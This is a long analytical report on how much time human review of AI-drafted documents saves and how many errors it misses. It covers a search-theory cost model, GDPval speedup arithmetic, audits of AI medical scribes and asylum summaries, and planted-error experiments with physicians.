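# Human Review of AI-Drafted Official Documents: Error Rates, Time Savings and Limits

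## The arithmetic of review time and missed errors

Many offices now use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that write new text on request, to draft letters, reports and job descriptions. A person then checks each draft before the office uses it. Reviewers can finish an AI draft sooner by reading less of it, so a time saving means little unless it is compared with the errors missed as a result. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines the two in one calculation. Lijo, an independent researcher, takes the core of the calculation from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to decide how long to keep looking for a target. An error in a draft is much like such a target, because the reviewer doesn't know where it is or whether it exists.

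### Minutes spent and errors let through

Write P for the minutes a person spends instructing the language model, L for the minutes spent waiting, and V for the minutes spent checking. Repair comes on top, but only when the draft holds an error and the reviewer finds it. So three more symbols are needed: q is the draft error rate (the share of drafts with an error that matters), s(V) is the chance that V minutes of checking turn up an error that is there, and R is the number of minutes a repair takes. The average time per document is then

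P + L + V + q · s(V) · R

and the share of documents that go out with an error still in them is

q · (1 − s(V)).

For s(V) Lijo uses Koopman's detection law,

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The law follows from one assumption: a reviewer who has not yet found the error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. A check lasting κ minutes then catches 63% of errors, one of 2κ catches 86%, and one of 3κ catches 95%. Each further stretch of reading buys less than the one before.

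In an invented example, a position description, the US federal government's official statement of a job's duties, takes 120 minutes to write without AI, and 5% of those written this way contain an error that matters. With AI, giving instructions and waiting for the draft take 10 minutes in total, 30% of drafts have an error, finding an error takes 10 minutes on average, and repairing it takes 15. The last two columns of the table add the time later lost to missed errors, at one hour and at ten hours each.

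| Way of working | Minutes per document | Released with an error | Total minutes if an error costs 60 | Total minutes if an error costs 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 120 | 5% | 123 | 150 |
| AI, 20-minute check | 33.9 | 4.1% | 36 | 58 |
| AI, 5-minute check | 16.8 | 18.2% | 28 | 126 |
| AI, no check | 10 | 30% | 28 | 190 |

Carefully checking an AI draft is better than writing by hand because it is faster and leaves slightly fewer errors. The choice between a careful check and a quick one is harder. The quick check saves about 17 minutes per document but lets through about 14 more errors per hundred documents. The break-even point is the minutes saved divided by the extra errors let through, which is 17.1 / 0.141, or roughly 121 minutes per error. The quick check is better only if correcting an escaped error later takes the office less time than that.

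Lijo borrows the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. Lijo sets no default value for an error, because a wrong figure in a board memo does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide. The calculation requires only timings of both ways of working and an audit of the finished documents from each. Few studies include the audit. One that allows the calculation is a trial in which consultants used GPT-4, a 2023 language model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, and Lijo puts the break-even there at about 48 minutes.

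The break-even point depends a good deal on the comparison. Compared with writing by hand, the same five-minute check breaks even when each missed error loses the office about 780 minutes, or 13 hours. An office that loses five hours to each missed error could see a clear gain over writing by hand and not notice that fifteen more minutes of reading per document would have saved more time.

### The error rate below which checking does not pay

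Call the later cost of one escaped error c, in minutes. It has to be larger than R, or nobody would bother to look for errors at all. One more minute of checking costs one minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still holds an unfound error is q · e^(−V/κ), the reviewer finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find replaces a later cost of c with a repair of R. So the extra minute is worth spending as long as

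q · e^(−V/κ) · (c − R) / κ > 1.

Before any checking has happened, V is zero and the exponential equals one. The condition becomes q > κ / (c − R). Lijo writes q† for the quantity on the right:

q† = κ / (c − R).

If drafts are wrong less often than q†, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. In the invented example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, q† is 10 / 585, or about 1.7%.

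A reviewer who judges the odds correctly keeps reading until the left side of the inequality has fallen to one. This happens when q · e^(−V/κ), the share of documents released with an error, has fallen to q†. That share therefore ends up at q† whatever the draft error rate was. Solving for V gives the best length of check, κ · ln(q/q†). The next table shows the example for language models of different quality, at ten hours per error.

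| Draft error rate | Best length of check (minutes) | Minutes per document | Released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.7 | 42.9 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 17.7 | 28.9 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 5.6 | 15.8 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0 | 10.0 | 1.0% |

Cutting the share of wrong drafts from 30% to 3% reduces working time by nearly two thirds but does not improve the quality of what the office sends out. The reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time, which is right on these assumptions because drafts that are less likely to be wrong deserve less reading. An office that buys a better language model in the hope of fewer mistakes may therefore work faster with the same error rate. Quality improves only once q drops below the threshold and checking stops altogether.

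A smaller κ, meaning errors that are easier to find, does lower the rate of escaped errors. Suppose each duty in the draft cited its source document, and the average search fell from 10 minutes to 5. With drafts still wrong 30% of the time, the released error rate would halve to about 0.9%, and the time per document would fall from 43 minutes to 32. Higher stakes also lower the threshold, since a larger c makes more checking worthwhile. Making errors easier to repair lowers it too.

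### Why over-trust looks fast

The reviewer in that table knows the true draft error rate. Suppose instead that 30% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 3% do. The reviewer will then check for 5.6 minutes instead of 28.7 and finish the average document in about 18 minutes instead of 43. Anyone who ranks staff by completion time will put this reviewer at the top. But 17% of the documents will go out with an error, ten times as many as when the reviewer knows the true rate. At ten hours each, the additional errors add about 92 minutes per document. After subtracting the 25 minutes saved on review, the office loses 67 minutes per document.

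In Lijo's general formula, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor m loses κ · (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per document, as long as both the true and the believed rates lie above q†. Overestimating the rate by the same factor loses less time. In the same example, a tenfold overestimate wastes only 14 minutes, all of them on needless reading. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable a tool is therefore does better to underestimate its reliability than to overestimate it.

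A fast and careless review doesn't prove that the reviewer over-trusts the tool, though. A reviewer with an accurate view of the tool will also check very little if missed errors do little harm, and Lijo makes the same point about experiments in which the answers have little consequence. The harm c often falls on someone other than the reviewer, such as the applicant who read the wrong requirements or the colleague who has to reopen the file. For a reviewer who will never hear about a missed error, c is in effect zero and finding an error only adds R minutes of work, so that reviewer does best by not checking at all, however bad the drafts are.

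Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, build a related model around this split. Their worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to verify the result. The worker and the institution measure benefit differently, so delegation can help the worker and harm the institution. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* also finds that a small change in the worker's skill or the AI's ability can abruptly move the worker from doing the task by hand to delegating with checks, or from there to delegating with none. In Lijo's formula, checking fades out gradually as drafts improve. If people behave more like Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's worker, an office might see careful review one quarter and almost none the next, after an upgrade that seemed minor.

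### What it takes to drop the review

An office may skip review when the draft error rate is below q†. No tool comes with a known error rate for a particular kind of document, so someone has to audit drafts and count the errors.

If the true error rate were q, the chance of k drafts in a row being clean would be (1 − q)^k. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below q†, the office needs a run of clean drafts so long that a tool with an error rate of q† would produce one less than one time in twenty. This takes ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) drafts, which for small rates is very nearly 3/q†, an approximation medical statisticians call the rule of three. In the example, where q† is 1.7%, the office needs 174 consecutive clean drafts. A test designed to allow one error needs about 275 drafts.

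The 174 audits also take 87 hours, because under the detection law used here an auditor needs 30 minutes per draft to catch 95% of errors. If a missed error wastes 100 hours rather than ten, q† falls to about 0.17% and the run grows to about 1,800 drafts. The result applies only to the language model and kind of document audited. An office that writes forty position descriptions a year would need more than four years to reach 174, by which time it would probably be using a different model and would have to start again. Under the rule, an office would in practice keep reviewing important documents that it produces in small numbers.

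### Where the assumptions give way

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that detection follows the exponential law, and that a repaired draft is sound. It also assumes that the reviewer picks the length of check that minimises total minutes, including time lost later, and commits to reading for that full length even after finding something.

The one-error assumption is plainly false for a long report, but the derivation still holds if the errors in a draft are independent, equally hard to find and equally serious. In that case, q is the average number of errors per draft, and the percentages become counts.

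The detection law matters more, because reviewers do not find all kinds of error at the same pace. A reviewer can see a wrong date in the draft, but can notice a missing duty only by comparing the draft with something else. If, again with invented numbers, half the errors take 5 minutes to find on average and the other half, the omissions, take 40, a 20-minute check catches 98% of the first half but only 39% of the omissions. That is 69% overall, compared with 86% under the single-κ formula, so the reviewer misses more than twice as many errors as the formula predicts. A reviewer who finds several mistakes early and then nothing for ten minutes could reasonably think the check is complete.

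Lijo tried two other detection curves, one in which reviewers find errors early and then find few more, and one in which they find errors slowly at first. Under both, the best length of check no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors that escape drifts as drafts improve. A reviewer can also run out of things to check. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, nine look-ups covered every line of a brief, and a reviewer that made all nine missed no errors. A complete check is also possible for a short form in which each entry has one source, though not for a report that makes an argument. Where a complete check is possible, the floor at q† disappears.

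The last assumption does not hold for the many people who stop at the first serious mistake, fix it, and send the document off. Suppose a missed error wastes ten hours and such a reviewer checks each document for the best length of time given that habit. If 30% of drafts contain errors, about 1.2% of documents are released with errors. If only 3% of drafts do, the figure is 1.7%. A better language model therefore leads to slightly more documents going out with errors, though I would not base a policy on such small differences.

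The formula does not account for errors introduced during repairs. A reviewer who sends the draft back to the language model to fix one thing may get a new error somewhere else. The formula also omits false alarms, the correct passages a reviewer stops to verify or needlessly rewrites. These add review time without changing which errors the reviewer misses.

The over-trust result is the most robust. Whatever the shape of the detection curve, a reviewer who expects fewer errors never has reason to check longer, so over-trust cannot lengthen the review or reduce the number of missed errors. The break-even calculation is also robust, because it uses only measured times and audited documents. The constant escape rate is much less robust, and Lijo reports no test of it on people.

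### Review time in GDPval

Whatever the detection curve, the tool can make the work at most H / (P + L + V) times faster, where H is the time by hand, because repair can only add to the time. This is Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) draws the same comparison and adds that the limit is most severe for unfamiliar work that is difficult to verify, where instructing and checking can together take longer than doing the task.

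The best-known numbers to put into such a formula come from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and had other experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks they made public, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do the work, and a grader needs 109 minutes to assess a draft. Their formula supposes that an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. In the symbols used above, the expected time is

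L + V + (1 − w) · H

where w is the share of drafts good enough to keep, for which they use the rate at which the AI's version wins. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft and had a win rate of 39%. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the speedup rises to 1.39. The comparison that ignores review altogether gives 90 times. For GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, the reviewed workflow was slower than having no AI at all, at 0.87 times.

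The assumption that every losing draft must be redone from scratch is pessimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, the one-try speedup would be closer to 2.2 times. At the other extreme, Lijo assumes that failed drafts take no time to fix, which gives a maximum speedup of 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6 times. Better drafts cannot raise that maximum while the review still takes 109 minutes.

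The 109-minute figure may not match the time an official needs to review a draft before release, because it records how long experts took to grade a task the first time they saw it. A grader has to learn the task from scratch and explain the verdict, while an official may already know the file. On the other hand, a grader doesn't have to sign the document. The formula also has no P term, because the tasks come with their full context written out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an office, someone has to spend time supplying that context.

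Other omissions make the human side look better. Patwardhan and colleagues count no time for reviewing the expert's own work, though most offices would review it, and they do not allow for the chance that it is unusable. The omission that matters most here is missed errors, since their formula assumes the expert catches every bad draft. They acknowledge that the analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

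### The same sum for 2026 models

Language models have since improved a great deal on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3%. It gives no new review time, so the speedups below for those two models apply the old formula to the new rates, with GPT-5's drafting time and the same 109 minutes of review.

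| Model | Drafts good enough to keep | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (published) | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 (published) | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (calculated) | 80.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (calculated) | 84.9% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| A flawless model (calculated) | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Review took up 30% of the working time with GPT-5. With GPT-5.5 it takes up 62%, and most of the remaining potential time savings are in review. These shares are hard to work out for the newest systems. An EconoTimes article on GPT-6 Astra's results on a test of abstract puzzles (October 2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for that model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* does cover late-2026 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top, but it ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and an Elo score doesn't give the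 share of drafts an expert would keep.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares how long experts took to do the same 220 tasks without AI and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window. The assisted times include prompting, waiting, review and correction. On an average weighted by each occupation's place in the US economy, the experts with AI took about 23% less time. That is a speedup of 1.3, lower than the figure of about 2.1 that the formula gives for Opus 4.7.

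Part of that gap is probably P, the time spent instructing the AI, which the formula leaves out. Some of it may come from differences between the experts, since different people worked with and without AI. But the assisted experts also seem to have produced better work. Zeinali and colleagues had another language model, GLM 5.2, do the tasks alone. An AI judge found that it matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted experts' work. If the judge is right, the assisted experts spent some of the time they might have saved on improving the result. The comparison doesn't show whether they also removed the errors, because the judge gave an overall verdict on each piece of work and didn't count the mistakes left in it. Without that count, the break-even error cost for the 23% can't be calculated.

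## Audits of how many errors AI drafts contain

Audits that could supply a draft error rate for Lijo's formula compare unedited drafts with their source material and count errors and omissions. Most of the careful audits cover medical notes, and very few cover ordinary office documents.

### Three tools that write medical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, tools that draft a doctor's note from a medical consultation, in *One note in three*. They put the same 142 consultations through all three and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. No real patients took part. The consultations came from two public research collections and from scenarios the team wrote. The team could not get a version number for any of the products, so the results can't be tied to a specific model.

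Language models did most of the judging. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, listed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the transcript, with instructions to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Two doctors checked separate samples without knowing which items the models had upheld. One agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12.

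The set-up partly caused some of these errors. The tools had no patient record, so they sometimes invented a patient's name or sex when the recording left it unclear, and they turned phrases like "yesterday" into calendar dates. If the invented names and sexes are excluded, 27.3% of notes still contain an error. If the invented dates are excluded as well, 24.8% do. An office tool that takes names and dates from a personnel file might avoid both kinds of error.

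The other errors more closely resemble mistakes that could appear in office documents. One note recorded a heart test as done when the clinic had not yet booked it, and another listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Two of the tools described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A tool that records a planned test as completed could just as easily record in minutes that a committee approved something it had only discussed.

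People also make mistakes in notes, so the 31.3% doesn't measure the extra harm done by using AI. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found a material discrepancy in every one, averaging about 7 per note in one collection and 11 in the other. It used a different procedure, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. The census covered no clinician-written notes, so it can't be used to calculate a break-even error cost.

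### How many of the errors are omissions

Errors of omission made up 23% of the findings in the census. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues collected, the share ranged from 54% to 86%. Biro and colleagues sorted 127 errors from two commercial products and found that omissions made up 54% for one product and 83% for the other. Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated consultations to five products and found that 76% of the errors were omissions. The 86% share is from Kernberg and colleagues, who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe.

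People judged the errors in those audits, whereas the census used AI judges and its rules made omissions hard to confirm. The AI judges upheld 25% of the suspected fabrications but only 6% of the suspected omissions. Fabrications are easier to confirm because they can be checked against the transcript, while someone can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't needed. The judges also rejected a suspected omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. In the companion paper, AI judges asked to tell a complete note from a copy with one fact removed did little better than chance. The human audits are therefore probably the better guide to how much is missing, although they tested older products.

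The disagreement almost disappears when the rates are measured as a share of notes. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors reported an accidental omission in 18% of 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and the census found one in 15.4% of notes.

Human evaluators also found many omissions in a test that Ontario's public purchasing agency ran before it approved 20 AI scribes. Each supplier submitted notes on the same two simulated consultations. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 17 of the 20 products missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one note, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine included invented information. These are counts of products, so they don't give the share of notes with an error. They may also understate the errors, because the suppliers produced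 the notes unobserved and could have submitted their best attempt. Accuracy counted for 4% of the maximum score, and a product could score zero on it and still be approved.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The closest thing to an audit of official casework is the UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It covers a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide asylum claims. The evaluation doesn't name the language model, but the tool is based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. In two eight-week pilots in 2024, technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information.

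The Home Office does not define either fault or report the number of errors per summary. Specialists may have passed summaries with small errors, so 9% is closer to the share of drafts that were unfit for use than to the share with any error. In the survey after the first pilot, 23% of respondents were not fully confident in the summaries that had passed, but only 26 people answered.

Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The officials logged their own times, on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

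The 23-minute saving doesn't account for the time specialists spent checking summaries. It also excludes the cases whose summaries they removed, which went ahead as usual. If those cases saved no time, the average saving across all cases is 0.91 × 23, or about 21 minutes. Checking would cancel the whole gain if a specialist took longer than that to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript. The Home Office doesn't report how long the checks took.

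The pilot also found that decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the pilot can't show how officials would have handled them.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) page about how the department keeps inaccurate summaries away from caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris said that decision makers must read all the evidence, that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, and that it was setting out arrangements for evaluation and feedback. The answer doesn't mention specialists checking each summary first. If that step has gone, caseworkers are now the first to check the draft, whereas the 23-minute figure comes from officials who didn't have to do that check. The pilot summaries also gave no references to the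 transcript, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time for that reason.

### Letters, reports and personnel documents

No audit from 2026 seems to have counted the errors in official letters, reports or position descriptions written with the latest models. The existing evidence is older or concerns related kinds of text.

The best-known figure for letters comes from a 2024 study by Shan Chen and colleagues, in which six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to simulated patient questions. About 7% of the replies risked severe harm if left unedited, usually because they were wrong about how urgent the problem was. The doctors would have sent 58% unedited. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 7% figure is mainly of historical interest.

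Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, tested newer models on letters that ask a US insurer to pay for a treatment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote 45 letters about fictional cases, with all the clinical facts given in the prompt. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters, but they reviewed only five in detail for this. Software scored the letters first, and the manual audit was mainly a check for marks the software had wrongly withheld.

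The administrative content was much weaker. Only 12 of the 135 letters specified how long the authorisation should last, and 90 had no billing code for the treatment. Neither item was among the facts in the prompt, so a reviewer would need to check the letter against a list of the insurer's requirements, not just the case file, to notice the omissions. The models must have supplied the codes in the other 45 letters themselves, and Awan and Raza recorded only whether a code was present, not whether it was correct.

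The résumé is the nearest thing to a personnel document. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had three small, older models rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit a job advertisement. Without safeguards, the models added or altered between 2.5 and 5.4 details per résumé, depending on the model, according to software that could detect only a few kinds of error. Most were names of cloud computing services that the advertisement listed but the candidate had never used. Indukuri and Agrawal wrote the advertisements to provoke such errors, so the rate is weak evidence about normal use. A model drafting a position description from a template might similarly add a duty that the post doesn't have.

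The worst result for official writing comes from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the AI bill summaries it tested met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1 reports that the test covered 3,000 summaries from six models over two years and judged them on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. A summary could fail for being badly organised, so the share containing a false statement may be lower than 97%. Some of the models may also be two years old.

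Short answers to the public did much better in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026). Human judges found 37 of 40 answers by a small language model faithful to the official sources, and the other three left out a nuance. Because the sample had only 40 answers, the true share of faithful answers could be anywhere from 80% to 98%.

Other studies report ratings, which can't be converted into error rates. According to the ACLU of Oregon, police managers rated AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, at about the 36th percentile instead of the 50th. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports quality scores of 70% and 78% for two AI-assisted drug applications.

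### Why the rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of such a spread can come from differences in the unit counted. A study cited by Fox and colleagues, in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes, also gives a rate of 1.47%, measured as a share of sentences. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, 2% of 2,160 data points were wrong. Neither figure can be compared with the census's 31.3%, which is a share of whole notes.

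The error rate also depends on how serious a problem must be to count as an error. For the GPT-4 replies, it is 7% if only dangerous replies are counted and 42% if every reply that a doctor would have edited is counted.

Fox and colleagues also varied how strict the judge was. They took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, and changed only the instruction to Claude Opus 5. The model had previously been told to reject any suspected error it could, but now it had to uphold any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on file, even if minor.

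| Judge and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The error rate an office uses as q in the formula has to cover the same errors as c, the time lost later when an error escapes review. Nearly every note has something worth correcting, but most of those errors would waste little time later. A manager who combined the 96.5% rate with the time lost to a serious mistake would have staff checking for far too long.

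Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as evidence. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an audit of numbers that AI writing agents added to or changed in 40 drafts. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 of 300 sampled numbers, about 4%, were wrong and disagreed about nine more. A human checker recomputed the 13 from the raw files and accepted six as correct, three of them because the checker treated an entry in a results log as proof.

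The last reason is that some models had the facts they needed and others didn't. Awan and Raza supplied every clinical fact and found no invented ones. In the census, the tools made up names where the recording had a gap. The résumé models had the candidate's full history, but the job advertisement called for experience that the history didn't include. An audit that gives the model a complete file will therefore tend to understate the error rate in an office where files are often incomplete.

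### From a rate per sentence to a rate per document

If each sentence has a chance p of containing an error, and errors strike independently, the chance that a document of n sentences has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention, as the sentence study found, a 10-sentence letter has a 14% chance of containing at least one. The chance rises to 36% for a 30-sentence note and 77% for a 100-sentence report.

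Real errors tend to cluster in the same documents, which lowers these figures. The 618 findings in the census include repeats, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they amount to about 265 separate errors, or 0.47 per note. If these errors were spread at random, about 37% of notes would have at least one, compared with the 31.3% observed. Other ways of merging the repeats give up to 529 separate errors, which would affect 61% of notes if spread at random. The formula therefore overstates the share of documents with errors, giving a result that ranges from slightly above the observed share to about twice as high.

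Errors in individual figures also add up across a report. The agents in *PaperAnchor* added or changed about 30 numbers per draft, so an error rate of 4% leaves an average of more than one wrong number per draft.

Repeated editing adds a risk that an audit of first drafts can't measure. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had language models repeatedly edit files from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Spread evenly, that is about 1.4% per round, though Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse and severe. Many of the files were code or specialised notation, so the rate for a letter may be lower.

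## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, experimenters plant errors in drafts, ask people to review the drafts, and check which errors remain.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

The planted-error experiment closest to ordinary office correspondence appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Biro and Ratwani describe it in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Their team gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send", and four of the replies contained an error.

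| Error in the reply | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medicine | The reply itself |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| Too little urgency about a possible blood clot | The patient's message, plus medical knowledge |
| General advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency | The message about the child, plus medical knowledge |

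Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a digest by the medical reference service Epocrates. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five noticed the ketoacidosis. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies. One physician corrected all four faulty replies.

For each error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the reply unedited. At least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited the reply but left the error in. An office that treats edits as evidence of a proper check would wrongly count those replies as properly checked.

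In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90% of the physicians agreed after the task that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These ratings are more reasonable than they may seem, because 14 of the 18 replies had no planted error. But a physician who has let a dangerous reply through and still thinks the drafts are safe has no reason to read the next batch more closely.

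On Lijo's detection curve, a reviewer finds a third of the errors after reading for about 0.4κ, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Finding 95% would take more than seven times as long. This relationship holds only if more reading helps. A physician who hasn't heard that the vaccination advice has changed could reread the reply repeatedly without noticing the error.

### Detection rates in other studies

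Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with public officials or lawyers. ACLU of Oregon describes ratings by 92 police managers, but these don't show which errors the managers would have caught. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) finds the same gap in law, where researchers have measured how often particular tools fail but not how likely a lawyer is to notice.

Most of the other figures are medical. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed medical summaries with the source documents beside them. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists listed the errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words, which a reader can detect from the report alone.

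| Reviewers | Task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians (Biro and Ratwani) | Edit and send replies to patients | About 33% |
| 3 clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | Review summaries against the source | 50% of omissions |
| 12 radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Find missing words in reports | 62% on average, ranging from 42% to 92% |
| 4 radiologists (*RadMatch*) | List all errors in reports with 5 to 7 planted | At most 60% to 84% |

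The last row gives an upper limit on the share of planted errors caught, because some of the errors the radiologists listed may not have been the planted ones. They listed 4.2 errors per reading of these reports, which is 60% of the planted errors if a report had seven and 84% if it had five. They raised few false alarms, listing only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

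Detection was highest where finding errors was the reviewer's only task. The physicians had to answer 18 patients, which is closer to the situation of an official with a queue of letters. The order of the rows is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways, including how obvious the errors were. The spread among the twelve radiologists, from 42% to 92%, is harder to dismiss. An office with a single reviewer depends on that person's detection rate and probably doesn't know which end of that range it is closer to.

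In *MEDEC* (2024), doctors judged whether a clinical note contained an error. Fox and colleagues report that one doctor was right 81% of the time and another 69%. These scores aren't detection rates, though they look better, because they also count error-free notes that the doctors correctly passed. The errors were all incorrect statements, with no omissions.

### Whether anyone can find an omission by reading

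Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that reading a draft cannot reveal what is missing from it. A lawyer can look up a suspicious case or check a quotation, but if the draft leaves out the precedent that decides the matter, the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't fulfil the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

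The physicians' results don't obviously fit this. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Biro and Ratwani themselves still write that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content, though they are discussing a separate test of AI note-taking.

Part of the explanation is that the physicians had the patient's message as well as the draft, though the PcMED Project mentions no patient records. The message about the child described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, which were evidence that the draft had left something out. Redoing the work meant reading a short message and thinking about the diagnosis, which a physician would probably do anyway. The experiment therefore tested omissions under easy conditions, with a short source and an expert reader, and three quarters of the physicians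 still missed the ketoacidosis.

Some of the factual errors also couldn't be spotted from the text alone, such as outdated vaccination advice, which looks the same as current advice. The similar rates may mean only that the physicians were bad at finding both kinds of error. They may also be a coincidence, because the experiment had only about two errors of each kind. When five out of 20 people catch an omission, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 47%, so the true rates for the two kinds could still be very different.

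Longer sources bring the reviewer closer to the situation Williams describes. Bedi and colleagues built software that marks source sentences a summary may have wrongly left out. To catch about 90% of the omissions, it had to mark 26% to 29% of the source sentences in two collections of shorter documents, but 62% to 72% in three collections of longer ones. A reviewer who has to reread two thirds of the file has redone much of the work. Officials checking a summary of a 50-page asylum interview would have a similar problem, unlike a manager checking a position description against a one-page list of duties.

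An omission may be harder to notice when the missing fact is still mentioned elsewhere in the document. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. If the main statement disappears, a passing mention may remain and give the reader the impression that the note covers the point. Similarly, a position description could mention supervising staff in its introduction but leave it out of the list of duties that decides the grade. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch this kind of omission. AI checkers also miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all seven that no AI system caught were omissions.

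So Williams is right about a reviewer who has only the draft. A reviewer who also has the source can find omissions, but longer sources take more time to check, and the available figures suggest that even careful readers miss about half.

### Managers reviewing job descriptions

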